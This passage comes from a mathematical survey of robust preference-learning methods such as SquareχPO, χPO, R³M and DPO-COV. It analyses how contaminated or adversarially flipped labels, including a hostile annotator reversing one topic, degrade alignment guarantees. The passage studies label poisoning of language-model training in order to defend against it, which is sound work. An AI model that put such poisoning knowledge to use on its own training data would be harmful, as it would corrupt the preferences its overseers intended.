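IPO also uses a squared loss, but applies it directly to the margin rather than to the sigmoid of the margin. In the form that Tang and colleagues give, the loss is (m−1)², which has no upper limit. At a margin of −4, the loss is 25 and the pull is 10, about ten times the pull under the log loss. At a margin of 4, a correct label has a loss of 9 and pulls the margin down towards 1.

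IPO rarely reaches large negative margins if the policy can fit each pair separately. When a share q of the labels favours one response, its average loss is smallest at a reward difference of 2q−1, which always lies between −1 and 1. This keeps the policy near π_ref even when all the labels agree. However, under the Bradley–Terry model the true reward difference is the log-odds, not 2q−1, so an IPO margin doesn't estimate it. When pairs share weights, large negative margins can occur, and wrong labels then have more influence the further they are from the prediction.

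Before Zhou and colleagues' work, Tang and colleagues had listed the Savage loss, 1/(1+e^m)², among the classification losses that nobody had yet turned into a preference method, and remarked that it had proved robust to outliers. (Their list describes it as convex, which it isn't.) Since 1/(1+e^m) equals 1−σ(m), the Savage loss is the same function as the Brier score of the recorded label, which Zhou and colleagues believe they were the first to propose as an alignment loss. Zhou and colleagues added the combination with φ and a proof of what it achieves under contamination.

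### What the theory assumes about the learner

SquareχPO needs the same realizability assumption as χPO: Π must contain the policy that maximizes the mixed objective under the true reward. This policy depends on β, so a class that meets the assumption for one β may fail it for another. A large network can approximate many policies, but nobody can check whether it contains this one. Weng and colleagues note that, for their online algorithm, a class that nearly meets the assumption adds an approximation-error term to the bound, so a small violation does limited harm. Bad labels don't make the assumption harder to meet, because the class has to contain only the honest preference probabilities and the contaminated ones can lie outside it.

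The theory also assumes that, under any policy in Π, the implicit rewards of two responses to the same prompt differ by at most V_max. Since φ(u) includes the term u, this limits every probability ratio to roughly V_max/β, which is very strict for long texts. If a network raises the probability of each token in a 200-token response by 10%, the response becomes about 190 million times as probable. At β = 0.1, its implicit reward is then about 19 million, compared with 1.9 under DPO. The ninefold increase that χPO allows in the earlier example corresponds to only 1.1% per token. An ordinary network can easily express policies with far larger increases, so its actual V_max is enormous.

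Huang and colleagues note that one could in principle remove all such policies from the class, because the policy the learner is looking for has implicit reward differences of at most 2R_max. They describe a class with this property, which contains the optimal policy for each reward function in a bounded class. But building these policies requires the constant Z(x), which nobody can compute for a language model. Clipping inside the loss doesn't solve the problem either, because it caps the predictions without constraining the policy. Their two-stage variant, which first fits a reward model and then applies the χ² penalty, has a guarantee that doesn't depend on V_max.

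Limiting every ratio caps the concentrability of every policy in Π at about V_max/β. Huang and colleagues argue that this does not assume away the coverage problem, because the limit follows from the mixed penalty and adds no further assumption, as the target policy already satisfies it. The cap also rises with the size of the dataset, because larger datasets call for a smaller β. A proof that relied only on this cap would get a rate of n^(−1/3) at best, compared with the n^(−1/2) that χPO achieves.

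Finally, the theorem applies to the policy that exactly minimizes the loss over Π, but in practice developers run stochastic gradient descent for a few passes and stop early. A lemma by Weng and colleagues partly addresses this. It bounds the error of every policy in Π by its excess training loss (the amount by which its training loss exceeds the true policy's), plus terms for sampling and contamination. Any policy that fits the labels at least as well as the true one therefore has the full guarantee, and an average excess of 0.01 adds on the order of 0.01 to the mean squared error in the preference probabilities. However, the true policy's training loss is unknown, so a developer whose run has stalled on a flat part of the square loss can't measure the excess.

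## Deriving the guarantee and reading its size

Zhou and colleagues proved the first bound for SquareχPO. When Huber contamination is the only fault in the labels, the gap J(π*) − J(π̂) is, with probability at least 1−δ, at most of order

κ·( √(log(|Π|/δ)/n) + √α ), where κ = e^(2R_max)·(V_max/R_max)·√(C^π*).

Weng and colleagues later proved a better bound for the same algorithm under the same assumptions, of order

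κ·( √(log(|Π|/δ)/n) + α ).

The last term, multiplied by κ, is the corruption floor, which remains in the bound however much data the developer collects. The new floor is ten times lower than the old one at α = 0.01 and a hundred times lower at α = 0.0001. The improvement, which Zhou and colleagues had predicted in their closing discussion, comes entirely from the proof.

Both proofs turn contamination into an error in the preference probabilities, then into an error in the rewards, and finally into a gap between policies. They differ only in how they bound the error in the probabilities.

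### From bad labels to wrong probabilities

For a given pair, let p be the true preference probability, q the recorded one, and p̂ the one that the learned policy predicts. Since q = (1−α)p + αb, the difference q − p equals α(b − p), which is at most α in size. (Weng and colleagues code the labels as −1 and 1, so in their version the average label moves by at most 2α.)

Suppose first that the data are unlimited. The average square loss on a pair is (p̂−q)² + q(1−q), and the learner cannot change the second term. SquareχPO therefore picks the predictions in its class that are closest to q in root-mean-square distance. By realizability, p is in the class, and it is within α of q, so p̂ must also be within α of q and therefore within 2α of p. Weng and colleagues describe this as a misspecified regression because the class contains p but the labels follow q, which may lie outside the class. The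 misspecification adds a squared error of order α².

The error is at most α instead of 2α if the class also contains q, or if the set of predictions is convex. In a convex set, the point closest to q can't be further from p than q is. The set of predictions a neural network can make generally isn't convex.

Zhou and colleagues lost the square root at one identifiable step. Because p̂ fits the recorded probabilities at least as well as p does, E[(p̂−q)²] ≤ E[(p−q)²], and expanding the squares gives

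E[(p̂−p)²] ≤ 2·E[(p̂−p)(q−p)].

Their proof reaches an inequality of this kind and then bounds |p̂ − p| on the right side by 1. Since |q − p| ≤ α, the right side is at most 2α, so the root-mean-square error e is at most √(2α). This treats the prediction as if it could be completely wrong on every pair, although the left side is the average of the same error squared. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality instead bounds the right side by 2αe, so e² ≤ 2αe and e ≤ 2α. At α = 0.01, the first bound is 0.14 and the second is 0.02.

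With finite data, a wrong candidate may fit the sample better than the truth by luck. On a label y, the loss of the candidate minus the loss of the truth is

(p̂−y)² − (p−y)² = (p̂−p)(p̂+p−2y).

The last factor is at most 2 in size, so the variance of this difference is at most 4e². The noise in the comparison thus shrinks as the candidate approaches the truth. Write L for log(|Π|/δ). Bernstein's inequality, a concentration bound that takes the variance into account, adds two sampling terms once the failure probabilities of all |Π| candidates are summed:

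e² ≤ 2αe + e·√(8L/n) + 2L/(3n).

Solving for e gives

e ≤ 2α + 3.7·√(L/n).

The constants here come from the version of the argument just given, since the published lemmas leave them unspecified. For a million policies, 100,000 labels, δ = 0.05 and α = 0.01, the contamination term is 0.02 and the sampling term is just under 0.05.

The argument uses only the root-mean-square size of q − p, so it also covers contamination rates that vary between pairs. Suppose 5% of the pairs have a rate of 40% and the rest have a rate of 2%. The Huber model would need α = 0.4 to cover this dataset, but the root-mean-square rate is about 0.09, and the bound holds with that number in place of α. In the extreme case where a fraction α of the pairs have a rate of 100% and the rest have a rate of zero, the root-mean-square rate is √α, and the bound again has the square-root floor.

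### From probabilities to rewards

With predictions clipped to the interval from −2R_max to 2R_max, converting errors in probability into errors in reward multiplies them by at most

e^(−2R_max) + 2 + e^(2R_max).

This is 9.5 for R_max = 1, 57 for R_max = 2 and almost 3,000 for R_max = 4. It is the source of the exponential in κ.

The factor is larger than it needs to be. The prediction can be as large as 2R_max, but the true difference stays within R_max, where the sigmoid is steeper. The worst case is a true difference of R_max and a prediction of 2R_max, which gives a factor of R_max/(σ(2R_max) − σ(R_max)). This equals 6.7, 20 and 227 for the same three values of R_max. It grows roughly like R_max·e^(R_max), so this small change in the proof nearly halves the exponent, but the growth is still exponential.

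The policy's implicit rewards are not clipped, and differences between them can be as large as V_max. Since a clipped prediction is off by at least R_max, removing the clipping multiplies the error by at most V_max/R_max, the second factor in κ.

### From rewards to a policy

Let ε be the root-mean-square error of the clipped reward differences, averaged over pairs from π_ref. Both papers use a theorem adapted from the work on χPO by Huang and colleagues, which bounds the gap by

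2·(V_max/R_max)·√C·ε + β·C + 2·(V_max/R_max)²·ε²/β,

where C is the coefficient C^π* of the comparison policy. The first term covers the error in judging π*. The second is the price of the penalty, which holds the learner back from copying a policy far from π_ref. The third limits how much the learner can lose by overrating its own policy, and it grows as β shrinks because a small penalty is a weak deterrent.

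The best choice is β = √(2/C)·(V_max/R_max)·ε. It makes the second and third terms equal, and the gap is then at most

(2 + 2√2)·(V_max/R_max)·√C·ε.

Inserting the bound on ε gives the theorem of Weng and colleagues.

### How large the floor is

Neither paper puts numbers into its bound, but the constants above make it possible. With R_max = V_max = 1, C = 4, unlimited data and a convex class, the error in the probabilities is at most α, the error in the rewards is at most 9.5α, and the gap is at most 4.83·2·9.5α, or about 92α. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, so the gap can never exceed 1. The bound is uninformative once α is above 1.1%, a rate that careless clicking alone could easily reach.

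Without convexity, the floor doubles to 184α, and the bound is vacuous when α exceeds 0.54%. The same calculation with the older √(2α) gives a bound that is vacuous once more than about one label in 17,000 comes from the bad source.

Part of this size is slack in the proof. If V_max = R_max, no predicted difference exceeds R_max, so the factor for inverting the sigmoid is e^(−1) + 2 + e, or 5.1, instead of 9.5. The policy theorem can also be sharpened. Its proof compares the score of π̂ with that of π*, and the KL penalty on π* is at most β·log C. Keeping track of the constants gives

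√C·ε + β·(C/2 + log C) + ε²/(2β)

when V_max = R_max, and every term is smaller than its counterpart in the published version. With both changes, the floor in the example falls from 92α to 23α. The table repeats the calculation for other values, again with V_max = R_max, unlimited data and a convex class.

| R_max | C | Floor with the published constants | Empty above | Floor with the sharper constants | Empty above |
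|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 92α | 1.1% | 23α | 4.3% |
| 1 | 100 | 460α | 0.22% | 104α | 0.96% |
| 4 | 4 | 28,800α | 0.014% | 261α | 1.5% |
| 4 | 100 | 144,000α | 0.003% | 1,160α | 0.35% |

These are the most favourable values of V_max the theorem allows. The floor grows in proportion to V_max, which is very large for an ordinary network.

These bounds are much larger than the loss that contamination must cause in a simpler problem. With one prompt, two responses and unlimited labels, we can always choose the response that wins most of the recorded comparisons. Contamination can reverse the majority only if the two rewards differ by less than log(1/(1−2α)), so the loss never exceeds this amount, which is about 2α for small α. At α = 0.01, the loss is at most about 0.02, while the general bound with its published constants allows 0.92.

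Adding more responses hardly changes this. If one prompt has any number of responses, with unlimited labels on every pair, we can choose the response that wins the most pairings. By an old result about tournaments, for every other response, the chosen one either beats it directly or beats a third response that does. In each recorded win, the winner's reward is at most log(1/(1−2α)) below the loser's. The chosen response's reward is therefore at most twice that amount below the best response's, or about 4α for small α. This bound does not depend on the reward range or on how rarely π_ref generates the best response.

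So κ arises because a real dataset has about one label per pair, and the learner has to generalize from some pairs to others. Contamination alone would not produce it. The square loss controls the error only on average over π_ref, so errors can be larger on responses that are rare under π_ref. The proof also relies on numerical reward estimates, although choosing a response only requires knowing which one is preferred.

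### What no method can beat

Weng and colleagues base their lower bound on *Locally Private and Robust Multi-Armed Bandits* (Zhou and Zhang, 2024), which studies the bandit problem of choosing among several options when some of the observed rewards are corrupted. Estimating a mean from n such observations has an unavoidable error of order 1/√n + α. Regression with a constant input is the same problem as estimating a mean, so the lemma for the square loss can't have a better rate. Weng and colleagues then argue that alignment is at least as hard as the bandit problem, because a preference label contains less information than an observed reward.

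They give this last step as a remark without a detailed reduction, but the example with two responses proves the part about α directly. If the rewards differ by log(1/(1−2α)), the bad source can make the recorded labels split evenly whichever response is better, so the data are identical in the two cases. A method that gives the first response with probability s loses a share 1−s of the difference if the first is better and a share s if the second is. In the worse case it loses at least half the difference, which is more than α, even with unlimited data. Sampling adds another limit, since with n clean labels on a close pair one standard error corresponds to a reward difference of about 2/√n.

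The theorem therefore has the right order in α and n. Weng and colleagues call it tight up to κ, a factor that does not appear in the lower bound. "Tight" here describes the order of the bound and not its size, because κ can be large. With V_max = R_max, κ is about 15 for R_max = 1 and C = 4, and about 30,000 for R_max = 4 and C = 100.

If the objective keeps its KL penalty, it is nearly flat around its maximum, so small errors matter less and the gap is of order ε²/β. For this case, a side result by Weng and colleagues gives a bound whose contamination term, apart from coverage, is α²/(βn), which would vanish as n grows. The division by n seems to be a mistake. In the same example, with two equally common responses and an even split of recorded labels, no method can guarantee a gap below about α²/(2β) when β is well above α, and inserting their own lemma gives a term of order α²/β. This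 lower limit is still small, at 0.0005 when α = 0.01 and β = 0.1.

Removing the exponential in R_max is a separate problem. *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration* (Chen, Chen et al., 2025) traces the exponential to comparisons against weak opponents, which good and excellent responses both beat nearly every time. The paper's algorithm collects labels during training and regularly replaces the opponent with the latest policy. The central lemma shows that if a response is at most one unit of reward better than its opponent, its shortfall in reward from the best response is at most 20·R_max times the difference between the two responses' win rates against that opponent. The number of labels needed therefore grows polynomially in R_max, which refutes an earlier conjecture that online methods could not avoid the exponential.

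The proof covers only clean labels. If the lemma could be combined with a contamination bound, an error of order α in the win rates would reduce the reward by roughly R_max·α instead of an exponential multiple of α. An offline learner can't use the same technique because π_ref has already generated both responses in every pair. It can learn from pairs of closely matched good responses only if π_ref produces them often enough.

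### When more data stop helping

The sampling term and the contamination term are equal when n is about L/α². Beyond that point, more labels of the same quality help little. For a class of a million policies and δ = 0.05, L is about 17, which gives the first row of the table. The second row is for a linear class with 1,000 features and uses the earlier estimate of 5.3 per feature for the logarithm of the covering number.

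| Class | α = 0.1 | α = 0.05 | α = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A million policies | 1,700 | 6,700 | 170,000 |
| Linear, 1,000 features | 530,000 | 2.1 million | 53 million |

With the constants derived above, the crossover comes at about three times these numbers. At the crossover, doubling the data lowers the sum of the two terms by 15%, and halving the contamination rate lowers it by 25%. A developer who can do either should therefore prefer cleaner labels, and the advantage of cleaner labels grows with n.

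For a network with a billion weights, L can be as large as 11 billion, which puts the crossover at about a trillion labels even for α = 0.1. Contamination can still matter in practice with far fewer labels. Fine-tuned networks generalize from far fewer labels than their number of weights suggests, so their effective complexity must be much smaller, though nobody knows how to measure it. It is easier to solve the formula for L instead. With 20,000 labels and α = 0.1, nα² is 200, so contamination is the main problem if the network behaves like a class with L below 200.

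### Choosing β without knowing α

The claim that SquareχPO doesn't require knowing α holds for its loss, but the proof sets β proportional to ε, which includes the contamination error. In the running example with unlimited data, the best β is about 0.07 at α = 0.01 and about 0.007 at α = 0.001.

Moderate errors in β loosen the bound only slightly. If β is wrong by a factor of two in either direction, the bound grows by 15%, and if it is wrong by a factor of ten, the bound becomes 3.4 times as large. Choosing β as if the data were clean is more dangerous, because that value shrinks like 1/√n while the contamination error does not shrink. The third term in the policy theorem is then eventually of order α²·√n, so the bound gets worse as the dataset grows.

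Suppose α = 0.001, and n is large enough that the sampling error in the rewards is a tenth of the contamination error. With the β for clean data, the bound is 0.37, compared with 0.10 for the best β. With a hundred times more data, the bound for the clean-data β rises above 1 and is vacuous. This growth reflects a real weakness, because the penalty is by then too small to keep the learner from favoring responses that it overrates for reasons that more data can't correct. However, a growing upper bound doesn't prove that the policy itself gets worse.

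An upper limit ᾱ on the contamination rate is enough to choose β safely, but the floor is then of order κ·ᾱ even if the true rate is far lower. SquareχPO needs this limit to set β, and *Robust and differentially private stochastic linear bandits* (2023) states a similar requirement more explicitly. Its algorithms need an upper bound on the probability of corruption, which it says may be difficult to estimate in practice, and it leaves an adaptive method to future work. The β in SquareχPO's proof also depends on C^π*, R_max and V_max, so α is only one of several unknowns. In practice, a developer will try a few values of β and compare the resulting policies, preferably with a small set of trusted judgements, since contaminated test labels would favour the policies that learned the contamination.

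### Does the log loss have a guarantee too?

Weng and colleagues leave the log loss as an open question, but standard inequalities already give it a floor of order α with unlimited data.

In that case, training with the log loss selects the p̂ in the class with the smallest average KL(q‖p̂), the divergence between the recorded and the predicted label distributions. Since p is in the class,

KL(q‖p̂) ≤ KL(q‖p) ≤ (q−p)²/(p(1−p)),

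where the first inequality holds on average over pairs and the last expression is the χ² divergence between the two label distributions (without the factor ½ used in the penalty). Because q − p = α(b−p), this expression is at most α²·e^(R_max). Pinsker's inequality bounds the other side from below: 2(q−p̂)² ≤ KL(q‖p̂). Therefore p̂ is within α·√(e^(R_max)/2) of q in root-mean-square distance, and p is within α of q, so the error in the preference probabilities is at most

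α·( 1 + √(e^(R_max)/2) ).

That is 2.2α for R_max = 1 and 6.2α for R_max = 4, compared with 2α for the square loss at any R_max.

Finite samples add the risk that a wrong policy fits the labels by luck. The argument used earlier for a known flip rate can be extended to control this, although neither paper on SquareχPO does so. There, the square root of the likelihood ratio for one label had mean 1 − H²/2, where H² is the squared Hellinger distance. Contamination moves the probability of either label by at most α, and the two possible values of the square root differ by at most G·H, where

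G = e^(R_max/2) + e^(−R_max/2).

The mean is therefore at most 1 − H²/2 + αGH, which is at most 1 − H²/4 + α²G². The remaining steps are as before and show that, with probability at least 1−δ, the best-fitting policy has an average H² of at most

4·log(|Π|/δ)/n + 4α²G².

The root-mean-square error in the probabilities is then at most 2·√(L/n) + 2αG. This argument requires only that the true probabilities stay away from 0 and 1, which bounded rewards ensure, so the loss can be unbounded. The later steps of the proof are the same for χPO as for SquareχPO, so χPO with its ordinary log loss also has a guarantee under Huber contamination, at least for finite classes and independent labels collected in advance. Its floor is of order κ·e^(R_max/2)·α.

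Under these bounds, the square loss is better by a factor of G, which is 2.3 for R_max = 1, 7.5 for R_max = 4 and about 150 for R_max = 10. The earlier example with 1% wrong labels on clear-cut pairs showed that some of this advantage is real.

The same bound holds for standard DPO's preference probabilities, because the likelihood argument uses neither clipping nor the χ² penalty. But an accurate fit on pairs from π_ref is not enough for DPO to compete with a well-covered policy, as the four-response example showed for clean labels.

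## Stronger adversaries and corrupted reward models

Suppose a dataset covers twenty equally common topics, and a hostile annotator reverses every label on one of them, which is 5% of all labels. The Huber model excludes this case, but strong contamination allows it because the adversary can choose which labels make up the corrupted fraction α. Guarantees against such an adversary usually have a corruption floor of order √α instead of α, and most hold only for linear models.

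### Why the choice of target matters

This derivation does not come from a paper, although several published proofs contain a similar step. Let p again be the true preference probability of a pair and q the recorded one. On the reversed topic, q = 1−p, so q and p differ by almost 1 when the pairs have obvious winners. On all other topics they are equal. The reversed topic contains 5% of the pairs, so the root-mean-square difference is about √0.05, or 0.22. If the annotator had spread the same number of reversals evenly over all topics, q and p would differ by about 0.05 everywhere, and the root-mean-square difference would also be about 0.05.

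By the Cauchy–Schwarz argument for SquareχPO, the root-mean-square error e of the learned probabilities p̂ is, with unlimited data, at most twice the root-mean-square difference between q and p. Under Huber contamination that difference is at most α, so e is at most 2α. An adversary who chooses which pairs to corrupt can make |q−p| equal to 1 on a fraction α of them. The mean square difference is then α and its root is √α, which raises the bound on e to 2√α.

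The cruder step in the first proof for SquareχPO, which bounds |p̂−p| by 1, gives a slightly better constant here, e ≤ √(2α). It also works for finite samples. Reversing one label changes the loss of a candidate, relative to the loss of the truth, by 2|p̂−p|, which is at most 2. Changing αn labels therefore shifts the average by at most 2α, however cleverly the adversary picks them. With L = log(|Π|/δ) as before, the sampling argument for SquareχPO then gives

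e² ≤ 2α + e·√(8L/n) + 2L/(3n).

SquareχPO thus keeps a guarantee for general classes when an adversary chooses which labels to change, with a floor of order κ·√α.

No other loss function can remove the square root from the error in the probabilities. If the class can express both the honest preferences on the topic and their reversal, the corrupted data look exactly like honest data from people with the opposite preferences. The two possible truths are 0.22 apart, so every method has an error of at least 0.11 in one of the two cases.

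The damage to the policy depends on what the adversary targets. If the policy gets one topic completely wrong, and that topic makes up 5% of the prompts, its average reward falls by only 5% of the reward difference on that topic. Attacking one kind of response can do more harm. Suppose that on every prompt π_ref gives one kind of response 2.5% of the time, so that just under 5% of the pairs compare it with something else. Suppose also that the true reward of this kind of response is 1 higher than that of all other responses. If the adversary reverses all the labels on these pairs, the data look as if its reward were 1 lower.

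A policy that gives this response 30% of the time has a concentrability coefficient of only about 4. A learner that avoids the response falls 0.3 short of that policy if the response is good, and one that gives it 30% of the time loses 0.3 if it is bad. Any compromise loses at least 0.15 in one of the two cases, even with unlimited data. If the adversary can change only a hundredth as many labels, the same calculation gives a loss of about 0.014, so the loss shrinks like √α rather than α.

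### Linear models with chosen label errors

*A Unified Theoretical Analysis of Private and Robust Offline Alignment* (Zhou, Wu and Orabona, 2025) proves guarantees for RLHF and DPO against an adversary who inspects the data and sets up to αn labels to any value, but leaves the prompts and responses intact. The RLHF guarantees are for rewards that are linear in d known features, and the DPO guarantees are for policies that are log-linear in such features.

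RLHF and DPO both reduce to logistic regression. If v is the difference between the feature vectors of the two responses, the uncorrupted label is 1 with probability σ(⟨θ, v⟩). In RLHF, θ is the reward parameter. In DPO, θ is β times the difference between the parameters of the optimal and reference policies. Any bound on the error in θ therefore leads to a guarantee for either method.

The paper's estimator also corrects for privacy noise. Without that noise, it is ordinary maximum likelihood over parameters of bounded length, and it has no step for detecting outliers. The analysis starts from the gradient of the loss at the true θ, which is an average of label errors multiplied by feature differences v. Errors from honest labels nearly cancel. Each v has length at most 1, so changing αn labels can shift the average by at most α in Euclidean length. But controlling predictions requires measuring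 this shift relative to how much the data vary in the same direction, and by that measure the limit is √α.

The example with one reversed topic reaches this limit. Suppose the topic has its own feature, which is 1 or −1 on its pairs and 0 elsewhere. Reversing the labels shifts the gradient by about 0.05 along this feature. The feature's mean square in the data is also 0.05, so the shift relative to its root mean square is about 0.05/√0.05 = √0.05.

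Leaving out constants and a regularization term, the error in the predicted reward differences is at most

(1/γ)·( √α + √((d + log(1/δ))/n) ),

where γ is again the smallest slope of the sigmoid over the possible reward differences.

After estimating θ, RLHF can choose a policy pessimistically. It scores each policy by the lowest value that any plausible θ gives it, relative to a fixed reference policy, and picks the policy with the highest score. The error above then enters the gap multiplied by √(d·K), where K is the relative condition number of the comparison policy π*. K is the ratio of how much features vary between responses from π* and the reference policy to how much they vary between the two responses in a data pair, taken in the direction where this ratio is largest. DPO has no pessimistic step, so its bound contains the largest relative condition number of any policy in the class.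 Zhou, Wu and Orabona regard this as the key difference between RLHF and DPO. DPO has a practical advantage, however, because it runs without an upper limit on α. Pessimistic RLHF needs one because the radius of its set of plausible parameters depends on α.

The floor becomes α/(γξ) if the features vary in every direction with a mean square of at least ξ. This uniform coverage assumption rules out much of what makes a strong adversary dangerous. In the one-topic example, ξ is at most 0.05, so α/ξ is at least 1 and the bound is vacuous. Since feature differences have length at most 1, ξ also can't exceed 1/d, where d is the number of features. With d = 100 and α = 0.01, α/ξ is again at least 1.

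It remains open whether √α is necessary when K measures coverage. The known lower bound is of order α, and the example with one kind of response doesn't settle the question because its loss is proportional to α for fixed K.

### When the adversary can also change the responses

*Corruption Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Mandal, Kamalaruban and colleagues, 2026; first version 2024) lets the adversary alter the trajectories being compared as well as the labels, in up to a fraction α of the comparisons. Each comparison is between two trajectories, and each trajectory is a sequence of H states and actions. The paper calls this Huber contamination, but the adversary inspects the data before choosing what to change, which makes it strong contamination. The environment is a linear Markov decision process, in which rewards and transition probabilities are linear in d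 known features.

The method first estimates the reward robustly by trimmed maximum likelihood. It looks for the reward parameter and the subset of (1−α)n comparisons that together have the highest likelihood. Solving this exactly is hard, so an algorithm alternates between keeping the comparisons that the current reward explains best and refitting the reward to them. It stops when a round improves the likelihood by less than α². Because the adversary can also plant extreme trajectories, before this estimation the method rescales the features with a robust covariance estimate and filters out suspicious ones.

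Trimming works when the other data contradict the bad labels. If all twenty topics share one parameter, the reversed labels fit badly and the algorithm drops them. But if the reversed topic has its own parameter, a parameter with the wrong sign fits those labels perfectly, so the algorithm has no basis for dropping them. The theorem for uniform coverage excludes such cases by requiring ξ ≥ 5α.

The second stage turns the estimated reward into a policy. Mandal and colleagues do this with an existing reinforcement learning algorithm that tolerates corrupted data when rewards are given. They treat the algorithm as an oracle, which means they rely on its guarantee but not on its internal details. How they call it depends on coverage.

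Under uniform coverage, one call with the estimated reward is enough. The floor is of order

((H³ + √(Hd))/ξ)·α·exp(2L + √(log(1/α))),

where L limits the length of the feature vectors, and a dependence on the failure probability is left out. The term with the square root grows so slowly that the floor is almost linear in α. Lowering α from 0.01 to 0.0001 reduces the floor by a factor of about 41 instead of 100.

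A bounded relative condition number is a much weaker assumption, but it no longer ensures that the estimated parameter is close to the true one. The method therefore keeps a set of rewards that explain the data nearly as well as the best one, and searches it for the most pessimistic reward. The oracle returns only a policy and an estimate of its value, so the search has to perturb the reward parameter at random and compare the resulting values. It divides the difference in values by the size of the perturbation, so a small perturbation magnifies the oracle's error f, while a large one adds error of its own. The best perturbation size leaves an error of order √f. Since f is of order √α, the final error floor is of order α^(1/4), or 0.32 at α = 0.01 before factors for H, d and coverage. The number of oracle calls grows like d⁵/α³, which is about a hundred billion for ten features and α = 0.01,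 ignoring constants.

The third result restores the √α dependence by using a better oracle. The derivative of the best achievable value with respect to the reward parameter is the average feature vector of the best policy. An oracle that also returns this vector makes the random perturbations unnecessary, and the number of calls falls to order 1/α for fixed coverage. Mandal and colleagues construct such an oracle under a further coverage assumption, a bounded "generalized coverage ratio", which limits how far the average features of π* lie in directions that the data cover poorly. The floor is then proportional to √α·H²·d^(3/2), where the last factor is 1,000 for 100 features.

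Zhou, Wu and Orabona found a reversed inequality in an earlier version of the proof for uniform coverage, and argued that the correct bound needs an extra factor of 1/γ, which is exponential in the reward range. The July 2026 revision contains an exponential factor, exp(2L). It is unclear whether this fully answers the objection, because reward differences also depend on the size of the reward parameter, which doesn't appear in the exponent. When only labels are corrupted and there is a single step, Zhou, Wu and Orabona's analysis improves the floor under a bounded relative condition number from α^(1/4) to √α.

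### A correction term for each comparison

Another approach lets the reward model explain away individual labels. Bukharin, Hong and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback*, call their method R³M. It gives comparison i its own outlier term τᵢ and models the probability of the recorded label as σ(mᵢ + τᵢ), where mᵢ is the margin of the recorded winner. Training minimizes the average of

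−log σ(mᵢ + τᵢ) + λ·|τᵢ|

over the reward model and all the τᵢ together. The penalty λ·|τᵢ| keeps most of the terms at zero. For a given reward model, the best value is

τᵢ = max(0, log(1/λ − 1) − mᵢ),

so the extra computation is negligible. The same term can be added to the DPO loss.

Substituting this value back gives the ordinary log loss above the threshold log(1/λ − 1) and a straight line with slope of magnitude λ below it. R³M is therefore the log loss with the gradient of each label's loss with respect to the margin capped at magnitude λ. At λ = 0.1, a label that strongly contradicts the model contributes a gradient of magnitude 0.1 instead of nearly 1. The loss stays convex in the margin, so it avoids the flat regions of the square loss, but such a label never loses its influence completely.

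The cap also exaggerates the majority's preference when honest annotators disagree. Suppose 60% of them prefer one response. At λ = 0.1, the fitted model gives that preference a probability of 93%, because the method treats the minority's votes largely as outliers. A larger λ reduces this bias but also weakens the protection against corrupted labels.

The guarantee covers a finite table of M combinations of prompt and response. At most k comparisons have a nonzero true outlier term, and none of these terms exceeds a constant T in size. The mean squared error of the estimated reward differences on the data is then, with high probability, at most

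(4/γ²)·( 4k/n + C₀·M/n )

for a constant C₀. If k is no larger than M, corruption doesn't change the order of the error. If k = αn, the root-mean-square error has a floor of 4·√α/γ, so the square root appears here too. The constant γ shrinks exponentially in T. Turning a preference of 99% into one of 1% takes a term of −9.2, which makes 1/γ about 10,000 or more. The theorem bounds the error of the reward but not the gap of a policy trained on it.

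The theorem is also of little use for evaluating the outlier terms, because it sets the penalty so that λ = 1 in the formula above. A label's pull is always below 1, so every estimated τᵢ is zero and the method reduces to ordinary maximum likelihood. The theorem therefore proves that an ordinary reward model tolerates a small number of corrupted labels. The evidence for using smaller values of λ is experimental.

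In their main experiments, Bukharin and colleagues train simulated robots from comparisons of short movement sequences. Their harshest test reverses the labels of the pairs with the largest true reward differences, much as a strong adversary would. The table gives the return relative to training on the true reward, averaged over ten runs, for the ordinary log loss and then for R³M.

| Labels reversed | HalfCheetah | Ant | Hopper |
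|---|---|---|---|
| 6.25% | 0.94 / 0.90 | 0.88 / 0.92 | 0.19 / 0.29 |
| 12.5% | 0.84 / 0.87 | 0.75 / 0.82 | 0.15 / 0.19 |
| 25% | 0.09 / 0.21 | 0.21 / 0.26 | 0.08 / 0.16 |

R³M does better in eight of the nine cases, but the standard deviation across runs is often larger than the improvement. With a quarter of the labels reversed, both methods lose most of their return.

The language experiments train Llama-2 7B on public preference data without added errors, with Claude 3 Sonnet as the judge. Against the starting model, DPO with outlier terms wins 64.1% of comparisons on dialogue and 62.1% on summarization, compared with 59.9% and 57.7% for standard DPO. With 800 test prompts, each figure has a standard error of about 1.7 points. A simple alternative is to train with DPO once, discard the pairs with a small learned reward difference, and train again. This wins 62.6% of comparisons on summarization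 but only 55.1% on dialogue, and it takes twice the compute.

The method gives positive outlier terms to 1.2% of the dialogue pairs and 10.8% of the summarization pairs. Bukharin and colleagues take this as a sign that the summarization labels are noisier. But a positive term only means that a pair's margin is below a threshold that depends on λ. The judge agrees less often with the labels of these pairs, but one would expect that for close calls as well as for labeling errors.

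### Corruption together with overoptimization and verbosity

Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Mitigating Corruption, Overoptimization, and Verbosity Simultaneously in Offline and Online RLHF/DPO*, extend the idea to a guarantee for policies. Overoptimization means that a policy exploits errors in the estimated reward, and verbosity is a learned preference for long answers. Their corruption model gives each comparison a fixed real number τᵢ*, and the label is 1 with probability

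σ( r*(xᵢ,a¹) − r*(xᵢ,a⁰) + τᵢ* ).

The sign of the shift depends on the two responses, not on which one was recorded as the winner. This corrects a mistake in the R³M paper, which adds the same term whichever response wins. Under that version, with equal rewards and a term of 1, each response would win with probability 0.73, and the two probabilities would add up to 1.46 instead of 1. The correction leaves the fitted loss unchanged, because the best estimated term always favours the recorded label.

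The DPO version of the method, DPO-COV, adds three things to the DPO loss: outlier terms, a penalty on length, and a fine-tuning term that raises the probability of preferred responses. The last of these supplies the pessimism. The theorem measures corruption by the total size S of all the shifts |τᵢ*|. For a class of rewards between 0 and R, the gap to the best policy is with high probability at most

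(G² + 1)·(3 + e^R)·√( (S + 5·log(N/δ))/n ).

N is the covering number of the reward class. The coefficient G measures how well the data cover the optimal policy and the preferred responses. The gap here includes the KL and length penalties. The reward class can be nonlinear, but it must be convex and contain the true reward. Methods with such a fine-tuning term can fail without convexity.

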